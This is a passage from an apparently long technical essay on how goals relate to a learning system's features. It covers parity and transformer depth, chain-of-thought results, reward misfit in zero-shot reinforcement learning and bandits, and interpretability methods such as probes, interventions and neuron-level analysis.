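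Parity shows how much the work needed to find a goal depends on the search method. Suppose the builder chooses some of the 20 features, and the machine has to scrap crates that have an odd number of the chosen features. Stating which features count takes 20 bits, and evaluating the rule takes at most 19 steps. But every wrong choice of features scores 50% on average, so a search guided only by the score may have to try all of the roughly one million possibilities, as with the washing unit's 20 switches.

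If the goal is known to be some kind of parity, the machine can do much better with individual crates and their correct labels. Each labelled crate gives an equation about which features count. On average, about 22 random crates are enough to identify those features, and solving the equations takes very little computation.

Neural networks usually learn by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors, which works badly for parity. Training works better if the examples include the running result after each feature, because the network then only has to learn how to combine that result with the next feature. These intermediate steps help for the same reason that partial scores helped with the switches. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning parity with such steps, and a much weaker one without them.

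### How much one pass through a network can compute

Computer scientists measure the computation needed to evaluate a combination of features by the size and depth of a circuit of simple logical operations. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) defines *size* as the number of operations in the circuit and *depth* as the length of the longest path from input to output. To compute the parity of 20 features, a circuit can combine the features in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 19 operations, but they fit into five rounds because the operations in each round don't depend on one another.

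Depth matters because most language models are *transformers*, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each run through the layers, called a *forward pass*, produces one token (a word or part of a word). A layer can do many computations in parallel, but it can use only the results of earlier layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

The precision of the numbers inside the network also affects what a single pass can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known results. If each number uses a fixed number of bits, one pass can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth built from "and", "or" and "not". Such circuits can't compute majority for inputs of every length unless their size grows faster than any polynomial. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the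 matching circuits can also use majority gates, which makes counting easy.

Parity is hard to find by gradual adjustment, but a shallow network can compute it by counting. One unit checks whether at least one feature is present, the next whether at least two are, and so on up to 20. The network then adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. The result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when three features are present and 0 when four are.

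Tasks where order matters are harder. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task equivalent to following an object through a series of turns, where the object can have any of 60 orientations. The same turns in a different order can lead to a different result, so counting them isn't enough. The networks received the correct running result at every position during training, but had to answer in a single pass. Networks with two layers kept track of about the first eight turns, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. On longer sequences, their final answers were no better than guesses.

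In theory, a network with a fixed number of layers should always fail on this task if the sequence is long enough. For circuits with majority gates, this conclusion depends on an unproved assumption. A simple program can solve the task by applying one turn after another, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether majority-gate circuits can solve every problem that programs can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe they can't.

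A network can fail even when a single pass is deep enough. He and colleagues also used a different set of 60 moves, for which a solution of fixed depth exists. On sequences of 128 moves, their four-layer networks got only 25% of answers right, because training hadn't found the solution.

### Writing down intermediate steps

A model can go beyond the depth of one pass by writing down intermediate results, which is called *chain of thought*. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can build on its earlier results. When He and colleagues trained transformers to write the orientation after every turn, the networks were 100% accurate at every sequence length up to 128. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 orientations. Filler lets the network compute at more positions in parallel,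 but it doesn't provide new results to build on.

The shortfall of a single pass is a cost by the definitions used so far, because further computation removes it without any new information. But that computation has to happen in sequence, so running many copies of the model in parallel would not replace the missing steps.

The number of written steps needed is closely related to the size of the combination. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T operations. So 76 steps are enough for parity over 20 features, even with only "and", "or" and "not". Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of steps may grow as any polynomial of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If the number grows only logarithmically,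 the transformer remains limited to the same class of shallow circuits as one that writes no steps.

In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that even a slight increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable. Suppose *r*(*n*) is a reasonable number of steps for an input of length *n*, and is at least *n*. Then for any ε above zero, some problems can be solved in about *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps but not in any fixed multiple of *r*(*n*) steps. For example, allowing *n*^1.01 steps is strictly more powerful than allowing a number of steps proportional to *n*.

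Their proof starts from older results that translate between written steps and the running time of ordinary computers. These translations lose some efficiency, so alone they show only that a very large increase in steps helps. Le and colleagues then suppose that some small increase never helps. By padding inputs with meaningless symbols, they show that the next small increase wouldn't help either, nor the one after that. Eventually these would add up to a very large increase that doesn't help, which contradicts the earlier result.

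Extra steps help only if the model gets them right. He et al. described the turning task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it found the correct orientation 62% of the time after four turns and 29% after eight. Without written reasoning, it never scored above 3%. In a separate test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the written reasoning of four models with filler lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, though they still solved 13% to 33% of the problems.

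Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for one Gemma 4 model with an input of 256,000 tokens. DiffusionGemma, a related model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text, has an upper bound of 608,016 if people can't interpret what passes from one revision to the next, and 23,571 if they can. These are limits on what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less serial depth.

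*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses a related measure and finds that, in openly available models, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Models have also improved more slowly without written reasoning than with it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability by how long a task takes a person, and finds that the length of task the best models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly once a year. Earlier research found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 (2023) to written reasoning.

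## What happens when the features can only approximate the goal?

A system that can combine its features in any way can express every goal that the features determine, though the expression may be very long. Some systems can only multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. For such a system, "outside the ontology" has an exact meaning. Suppose it has *d* features, φ₁ to φ_d, and the goal is a reward *R* that varies from one situation to another. The system can express the goal if some choice of weights gives

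*R* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*_dφ_d

in every situation. Mathematicians then say that *R* is in the *span* of the features. If no weights achieve this, we can measure the misfit by ε, the largest error that remains in any situation under the best choice of weights.

Goal C is to scrap crates that are red or strapped but not both. Its misfit is 0.5 if the crate machine can use only a constant, a weight for red and a weight for strapped. Let the correct value be 1 for crates it should scrap and 0 for the others. Under any choice of weights, the scores of a plain blue crate and a strapped red crate have the same total as the scores of a plain red crate and a strapped blue crate. The correct values total 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the four errors must make up a difference of 2, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Scoring every crate 0.5 achieves this minimum, but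 those scores don't distinguish the crates to scrap from the others.

### Learning the behaviour before the goal

Weighted sums are common in *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, in which an agent first learns about its environment without being told the goal. It then receives a new reward and has to pursue it without more training or planning. One of the main methods uses *successor features*. For a given policy, the successor feature ψᵢ is the expected discounted total of the feature φᵢ from now on if the agent follows that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the policy is the sum of its successor features with the same weights.

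Suppose a delivery robot tracks the parcels it delivers and the battery charge it uses. A fast policy leads to discounted totals of 8 parcels and 5 units of charge, and a slow policy leads to 6 parcels and 1 unit. If the new reward is 1 per parcel minus 0.2 per unit of charge, the fast policy is worth 7 and the slow one 5.8. If the reward instead subtracts 1 per unit of charge, the values are 3 and 5, and the robot can switch to the slow policy without learning anything new.

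An agent can store several policies and take whichever action has the highest value under any of them, which works at least as well as following any single one. Or it can train a single network to produce a suitable policy for any weights. When the new reward comes as a list of sample states and their rewards, the agent usually chooses the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared error.

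The features have to be in place before anyone knows the goals. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call this "the curse of φ" and give a bound on the agent's loss that has three parts:

- 2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of the features) × (distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy)
- 2/(1 − γ) × ε
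- (size of the new weights) × (largest error in the learned successor features)

Storing more policies reduces the first part, and better training reduces the third. The second part remains even with perfect training. The approximate and true rewards differ by at most ε at each step, so the agent misjudges the value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). As with merged states, it may undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own, which doubles the possible loss.

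If γ is 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent with a misfit of 0.01 loses at most 2 points out of a possible 100. With a misfit of 0.5, as in Goal C, the bound is 100, so it guarantees nothing. The loss can reach the bound. Suppose one action always earns 0.51 and another 0.49, and the closest weighted sum gives both 0.50. The agent could then choose the second action every time and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 points in total. But the loss grows only in proportion to the planning horizon, whereas the bounds for merged states grew at least with its square.

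Di Ventura and colleagues also computed the errors exactly in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. Each feature indicated whether the agent was in a particular block of cells, so a weighted sum could assign only one reward to each block. Smaller blocks reduced the misfit, which vanished once there were enough features to represent every reward. But other errors grew. An agent with a fixed number of stored policies had policies for a smaller share of the possible weights, and a network that covered all weights predicted its successor features less accurately. The total error stayed at a similar level.

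*Forward-backward representations* do not assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. They approximate how often the agent will visit each state, using two lists of *d* numbers, one for the starting point and one for the state visited. They can handle any reward if *d* is large enough, but when it is too small, the error is in the predicted visits rather than in the representation of the reward. In the Four Rooms test, this error was large but fell as *d* increased.

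### Choosing better weights

The weights that fit the reward most closely may not lead to the best decisions. For Goal C, least squares gives every crate a score of 0.5, so the machine has to guess and gets 50% right. If it instead gives red and strapped a weight of 1 each and scraps every crate that scores above 0.5, it gets 75% right, although its average squared error is four times as large.

Ollivier (2025) examines when fitting the reward by least squares is the right approach, in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*. A finite list of weights can't distinguish all possible rewards, so the agent must treat some alike. Suppose a corridor has nine cells numbered from −4 to 4, and the agent's only feature is its position. If cell 2 has a reward of 1 and the other cells have none, least squares gives a weight of 2/60. A reward of 2 in cell 1 alone gives the same weight. The fitted reward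 is highest at the right end, so the agent walks past cell 2 and stays in cell 4.

Ollivier proves that acting on the fitted reward is best on average if the rewards of different states are independent random numbers. This may not hold for other kinds of goal. If the agent knew that exactly one cell had a reward of 1, it could work out which cell from the weight of 2/60, because every cell gives a different weight. But an agent that acts on a weighted sum of positions can't use this information.

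In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) changed only how the agent chooses its weights. They proved that the agent's loss is at most the largest reward error multiplied by a measure of how differently the chosen policy and the best policy distribute their time over the states. The loss is therefore zero if the agent divides its time among the states as the best policy does, even if its reward estimates are wrong. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them so that high-reward states score well above low-reward ones. A penalty keeps the new scores close to the least-squares scores. The adjustment took less than 1.5 seconds of computing per task.

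On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate for all five sets of features tested, from 13–41% to 18–45%. The gains were smaller when the agents worked from images, between 0.1 and 6 percentage points. BLS also improved results on 18 of 20 movement tasks and 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid, where most states had some reward. Two earlier methods averaged 21% and 28% on the navigation and manipulation tasks after 20 episodes of practice on each task, compared with 35% for BLS without practice.

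More features did not make up for badly chosen weights. In one maze, the success rate with least squares fell from 74% with 50 features to 9% with 500, probably because the agent had to estimate more weights from the same number of sample rewards. BLS stayed between 80% and 88% throughout. Both methods used the same features and policies, so the features can't have caused the part of the shortfall that BLS removed. The agents still failed more than half the time on average, and the experiments don't show how much of that is due to misfit.

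Other researchers have changed the features instead. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, 2026) added a training penalty that concentrates information about rewards in fewer features, which made the fitted reward stand out more sharply at the states that matter. The method had the best average performance in nine of 13 domains.

### Searching with imperfect features

So far, somebody has supplied the agent with sample rewards. An agent may instead have to discover the reward by trial and error, as the crate machine did when only one of its washing unit's 2²⁰ settings worked. Features can make this search much shorter. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of *d* features, *d* well-chosen trials can determine the weights.

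*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that this advantage can disappear if the features are only approximately right. In its example, an agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, and only one end point has a reward. With 18 choices, there are 262,144 end points, and an agent without useful features has to try about half of them on average.

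We can now give each end point its own random direction in a space with *d* dimensions and use the direction's *d* coordinates as its features. At most *d* directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, all 262,144 directions can be close enough to perpendicular that the dot product of any two is between −0.1 and 0.1. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1.

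If we use the coordinates of the rewarded end point as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 there and within 0.1 of zero everywhere else, so the features fit the reward to within 0.1. But they would fit equally well if any other end point had the reward, because one can draw the directions without knowing where the reward is. Each failed trial rules out only one end point, so the agent is no better off than without features. Doubling the number of dimensions to 20,000 allows 36 choices and about 69 billion end points.

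Du and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if the agent knows where every choice leads and lacks only the reward. It can also occur when the features express the best decisions exactly. With one weight for each choice, a single feature that is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right" can describe the correct path. But the agent still has to find the right sign for each weight, and it learns nothing until it reaches the end.

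Du and colleagues argued that such problems may arise in practice, since almost any random set of features has this effect in their example. Van Roy and Dong replied in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) that the features in the example are uninformative. Enough random features can fit any reward fairly well, so a fairly good fit doesn't show that the features are related to the reward, although a close fit with only a few features does.

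The relevant quantity is ε√*d*, which is 10 in the example with 10,000 dimensions. Van Roy and Dong proved that an agent can efficiently find an action within 0.25 of the best if ε√*d* is at most 0.01. For 100 features, that condition means a misfit ε of at most 0.001. They chose this threshold for simplicity, and efficient search is also possible somewhat above it.

### How much accuracy a short search can guarantee

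Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, proved a guarantee that holds for any set of features. The agent tries a small set of actions that covers the range of the features well, fits the weights, and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Each prediction is a combination of the rewards the agent observed. The multipliers in this combination may be positive or negative, but their sizes add up to at most √(2*d*). Each observed reward can differ from the best weighted sum by ε, so these errors contribute at most ε√(2*d*) to a prediction. The predicted action's own misfit adds another ε. As before, the agent may underestimate the best action and overestimate another, so its loss is at most

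2ε(1 + √(2*d*))

The table shows the guarantee for a misfit of 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Features | ε√*d* | Largest possible loss under the guarantee | Trials needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | about 50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | about 630 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.91 | about 7,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | none (the formula gives 2.85) | about 89,000 |

With 1,000 features, about 7,700 trials guarantee a loss of at most 91 times the misfit. For the worst sets of features, no method can do much better with a reasonable number of trials. Reducing the loss to twice the misfit can take more than 10 trillion trials. In tasks with many steps, the upper limit on the loss also grows with the square of the planning horizon.

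An agent that already knew the best weights would lose at most 2ε on a single choice, however many features it had. The factor of √*d* therefore comes from the search. An agent could avoid it by trying every action until it found the best one, but this may be hopelessly slow.

Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem, because only the average error matters. Predicting a reward of zero for every end point in the tree is almost always right. Lattimore and colleagues note that the average squared error in prediction tasks approaches a level set by ε², without an extra factor of *d*, as the number of examples grows. But an agent looking for the best action has to find the one exception, and predictions can miss it and still have a low average error.

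Acting for longer doesn't necessarily help either. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, a 2025 paper on repeated choices, a known method with *d* features and a misfit of ε has a total loss over *T* rounds of at most about *d*√*T* + ε√*d*·*T*, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 features, a misfit of 0.01 and a million rounds, each term comes to about 0.1 per round. Over more rounds, the first term's per-round value keeps shrinking, but the second's stays at 0.1.

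If the misfit is large enough, features may not help at all. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives a threshold for how much misfit the agent has to allow for. This threshold is never more than the difference between the best and worst rewards, and above it, the theoretical minimum number of trials is the same as without features. The same is effectively true for an agent that knows its features are imperfect but has no upper limit on the error.

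### When only a few features matter

In the tree example, the weights are the coordinates of a random direction, so nearly all of the 10,000 features matter a little. Many practical goals may depend on only a few features, even if the agent doesn't know which ones. Dong and Yang (2023) proved in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that if only *k* features have nonzero weights, an agent can get within a fixed multiple of ε of the best reward in roughly (*d*/ε)ᵏ trials.

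Their method lists every set of *k* features together with a grid of possible weights. The agent looks for an action on which two of these candidates clearly disagree, tries it, and eliminates a candidate that the result contradicts. If two features out of 1,000 matter and the misfit is 0.1, this takes about 50 million trials, up to a constant factor. The number of trials grows only as a power of *d* for fixed *k*, but it grows exponentially with *k*. Dong and Yang showed that some exponential growth in *k* is unavoidable if the agent needs a loss close to the misfit. A much shorter search is possible if the agent accepts a loss of about *k* times the misfit.

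Long tasks remain difficult even with sparse weights. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) gives a method that loses about 2ε*H* on a task with *H* steps when sampling errors are negligible. If the total reward is at most 1 and the misfit ε is 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.2 over ten steps, but over 50 steps the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that no method can do much better without an exponential number of trials. The loss grows with the length of the task because an error of ε in the estimated values can hide a small reward at every step, and these rewards add up.

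### What a richer read-out would change

The misfit is a limit only while the read-out stays the same. Under Goal C, giving the machine the product of colour and strap as an extra feature reduces the misfit from 0.5 to zero. For the parity goal with 20 features, however, adding products of pairs doesn't reduce the misfit, which stays at 0.5 until the system includes the product of all 20.

Extra features also make the weights harder to find. Adding the product of every pair turns 100 features into 5,050. If the larger set fits the reward exactly, the agent needs 5,050 well-chosen trials instead of 100. If a misfit of 0.01 remains, the guarantee from Lattimore and colleagues rises from 0.30 to 2.03, which is too high to be useful. This guarantee improves only if the products reduce the misfit to less than a sixth of its original size.

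*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) presents an agent that does not use every feature for every goal. The agent uses a forward-backward representation and first describes the goal with a few coarse features. If these indicate that the reward is in the top left corner of a room, the next features can concentrate on that corner. The description of the goal is then no longer a fixed set of weighted sums, and two such stages can in theory represent any way of assigning descriptions to rewards.

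In Cetin and colleagues' experiments, this improved performance by 15% on tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach a precise position, and the gains were moderate overall. Better methods for learning policies from recorded data mattered more, often raising performance from almost complete failure to a satisfactory level. They conclude that the range of goals the agent could express was not the main limitation in these environments. But most of the tasks involved moving a simulated body, and features learned from movement probably fit such goals better than they would fit arbitrary ones.

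## How can one tell which case a real network is in?

We know the crate machine's features because we chose them, but nobody chooses the features of a trained neural network. When the network processes an input, each neuron takes on a numerical value, called its *activation*, and researchers have to work out what these values track. The theorem from Richens and colleagues lets one infer a world model from an agent's choices, but one has to examine the activations to learn how the network stores that information and how hard it would be to use for a new goal.

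### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. To test a crate-sorting network for information about contamination, one could record its activations for thousands of crates with known laboratory results, train the probe on most of them and score it on the rest. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes weighted sums of the activations and adds constants, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes. If it beats guessing on the new crates, the activations contain information about contamination that a weighted sum can extract, though the network may not use it.

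A probe can also fail to find information that the network does represent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers tried to read the board from the activations of a network trained on the game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc had high error rates, while probes with two layers had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers used them to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move, instead of which were black or white. The network was the same throughout, so the first failure came from combining a linear probe with the wrong categories.

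In an *intervention*, we change some of a network's activations while it is running and observe how its behaviour changes. In an *interchange intervention*, we run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose a network sorts crates under Goal C, and some group of neurons seems to carry colour. If we copy that group's activations from a blue crate's run into a red crate's run, the network should reverse its decision, because a change of colour always reverses the right answer under Goal C. The share of such swaps that have the predicted effect is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

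A successful swap shows that the copied activations affect behaviour, which a probe can't show. But the mechanism may not be the one the researcher had in mind. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear methods for locating a feature can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the one being sought. In one experiment, such a method made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

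### Finding features without labels

Probes and interventions of this kind test only for features that somebody has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a long list of directions and is trained to rebuild each set of activations by adding up a few of them. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each direction and try to name it. This can reveal features that nobody was looking for, but the list isn't complete. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simple linear methods at predicting known properties, so a referent's absence from the list is weak evidence that the network doesn't track it.

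Another method lists the concepts that a language model is ready to put into words at a given point. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the model can use these concepts for flexible reasoning, but that much more of its processing is automatic. A goal could depend on something in that automatic processing.

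All these methods can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

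An untrained network is one useful comparison. If a probe detects contamination equally well before and after training, training probably didn't create a feature for it. The activations may still contain the information, since a random network can pass on much of its input, and in that case the lack of a learned feature doesn't prevent a probe from recovering it.

### How any network can match any algorithm

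To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers look for an *alignment map*, a rule that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. If swapping the translated variables always changes the output as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is empty if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Any network then matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

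- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. By the second assumption, the network's input can be identified from its activations, so the map can list the value of each of the algorithm's variables for that input. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered variables back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations produce the output that the algorithm would give, so the map can use those. The network doesn't need to compute any of the variables. Sutter and colleagues describe the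 result as a form of extreme overfitting.

They also trained such maps in practice. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to decide whether "the first two groups match" and "the last two groups match" had the same truth value. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer pointed to a particular location. The most complex map reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

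The other main test used Pythia, a family of language models. The models read about one person giving something to another and had to name the recipient. The algorithm works out the order in which the two names appear, then picks the right one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, while an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. The untrained models violated the fifth assumption because they can't solve the task.

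Some matches failed. In the first task, an algorithm that copies the first group of numbers stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was too small to express the translation.

### Why the read-out needs a bound

Suppose the crate machine tracks colour, strap and all six digits of the serial number. The table shows the best average accuracy that different read-outs can reach for Goal C, for the earlier case in which the contaminated crates are those with an odd digit sum, and for random contamination, as in Goal A.

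| Read-out | Red or strapped, not both | Odd digit sum | Random contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| Short calculation | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Table of serial numbers, on crates it lists | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Table of serial numbers, on new crates | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the read-out is limited to weighted sums, the digit-sum goal looks like a case of wrong grain, because the machine does somewhat better than guessing but can't reach 100%. If the read-out can do a short calculation, the goal is a composition of features the machine already has. If the read-out can be a large enough table and there are no new crates, even random contamination seems to be in the ontology. A claim that a goal lies outside a network's ontology is therefore incomplete without a bound on the read-out, and the border between absent referent and long composition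 depends on that bound.

The bound should reflect what will use the features. A linear bound is right for the agents described earlier that represent every reward as a weighted sum. If engineers plan to retrain a network's last ten layers, the bound should allow any read-out those layers can learn to compute. A more powerful read-out can show that the information is present, but not that the system could use it within its resources.

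### How simple should the map be?

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance fairly closely during training, as one would hope if the map were detecting something the model had learned. But the map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

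Restricting the map also risks missing real features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cited small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them non-linearly. Even a linear representation may need several dimensions. For instance, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

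*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen the vectors they act on, so a map can't amplify a weak signal into a strong one. Probing researchers have also proposed measuring a probe's description length along with its accuracy. A table with one bit for each six-digit serial number needs a million bits, whereas the rule "the digit sum is odd" needs very few, so the rule would score better even if both were equally accurate.

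Another reply is to require that the map work on new data. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on names that were absent from its training data, which is good evidence that it had memorised details of the examples. But the maps in their main experiments did work on new examples similar to the training data, so the test cases have to differ from the training data in ways that would expose memorisation.

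*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds three safeguards: using separate parts of the network for separate variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It concludes that these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### When "exactly one of two" is readable after all

A weighted sum of two features can't express "exactly one of *a* and *b*", but a network might store that combination as an additional feature. In 2024, an interpretability researcher set out to disprove a colleague's claim that language models often store such combinations even when they have no obvious use for them. The researcher put "Alice:" in front of half of a set of true and false statements about the locations of cities and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The researcher then ran the language model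 LLaMA-2-13B on the statements and tested whether linear probes could predict various features from its activations at the final full stop.

The probes were almost perfectly accurate at detecting whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true. They still succeeded after the researcher subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and plain statements, which stopped linear probes from detecting negation. The researcher found the same for every pair of features tried, and conceded that the colleague had been right. Someone else tried a similar test on another model and got at most 75% accuracy for the combination, which is weaker evidence because a weighted sum of the two separate features can reach 75%.

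If a network represented "exactly one of *a* and *b*" for every pair of features, it would also represent combinations of those combinations, and 20 features would give about a million of them. Probes should then generalise badly. Suppose *b* is always false in the training data. Then "*a*" and "exactly one of *a* and *b*" always match, so a probe for *a* gives weight to both. When *b* is true, the second feature is the opposite of the first. If both signals are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe can only guess. In practice, however, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's.

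The combined feature may be much weaker. If its signal is a fifth as strong as *a*'s, a typical linear probe gives it a fifth of the weight, so it contributes 0.04 to the score for every 1 from *a*. The total falls only from 1.04 to 0.96 when *b* changes, so the probe is still right. The researcher did find that the combination of "Alice" and negation accounted for less of the variation in the activations than either feature alone.

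The combinations had several possible explanations. Large networks might produce them by chance, but the researcher rejected this after repeating the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The model might compute many combinations early on because it doesn't yet have the information to select the ones it will need. The combinations might also be by-products. If the same neurons help compute *a* and *b*, the presence of *b* slightly changes how the network represents *a*, and a probe can detect the difference.

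*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) later showed how by-products can arise in a small network. Newgas trained networks to compute "both *a* and *b*" for every pair of 100 inputs, with only three active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every answer. For any pair, the neurons fell into four groups: A responded positively to both inputs, B1 only to the first, B2 only to the second, and C to neither. In a simplified version with typical activations, 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) equals 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise.

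The same groups also give "exactly one of *a* and *b*", as 6.7 × (B1 + B2 − 2C), although nobody trained the network to compute it. This read-out needs weights of up to 13.3, while reading out *a* alone needs weights of no more than 4, so a penalty on large weights would tend to push a probe towards the basic feature. Limiting the size of the weights could therefore exclude many accidental combinations. The experiment shows that combinations can arise as by-products, but it doesn't establish that LLaMA's did.

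### Are neurons the basic units?

Before searching for a goal in a network's features, it helps to know where the features are. For several years, the leading view was that networks use *superposition*, storing more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, nearly perpendicular to the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store in linearly readable form may grow exponentially with its neuron count. But each neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum, so the network can't read all these features at once.

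*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single job. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have expanded what they detect in small steps. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

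Cammarata also trained image networks of very different sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had several more specific ones. If this is typical, having too few neurons will tend to produce wrong grain, and a larger network may represent the distinction that a goal depends on.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supported this view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with experiments on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised subnetworks ("experts") raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant mode, although some mixed unrelated roles. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a small sample of text could easily miss. In response, testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty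 of Interpretability* that such findings depend on the inputs researchers test.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's author, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

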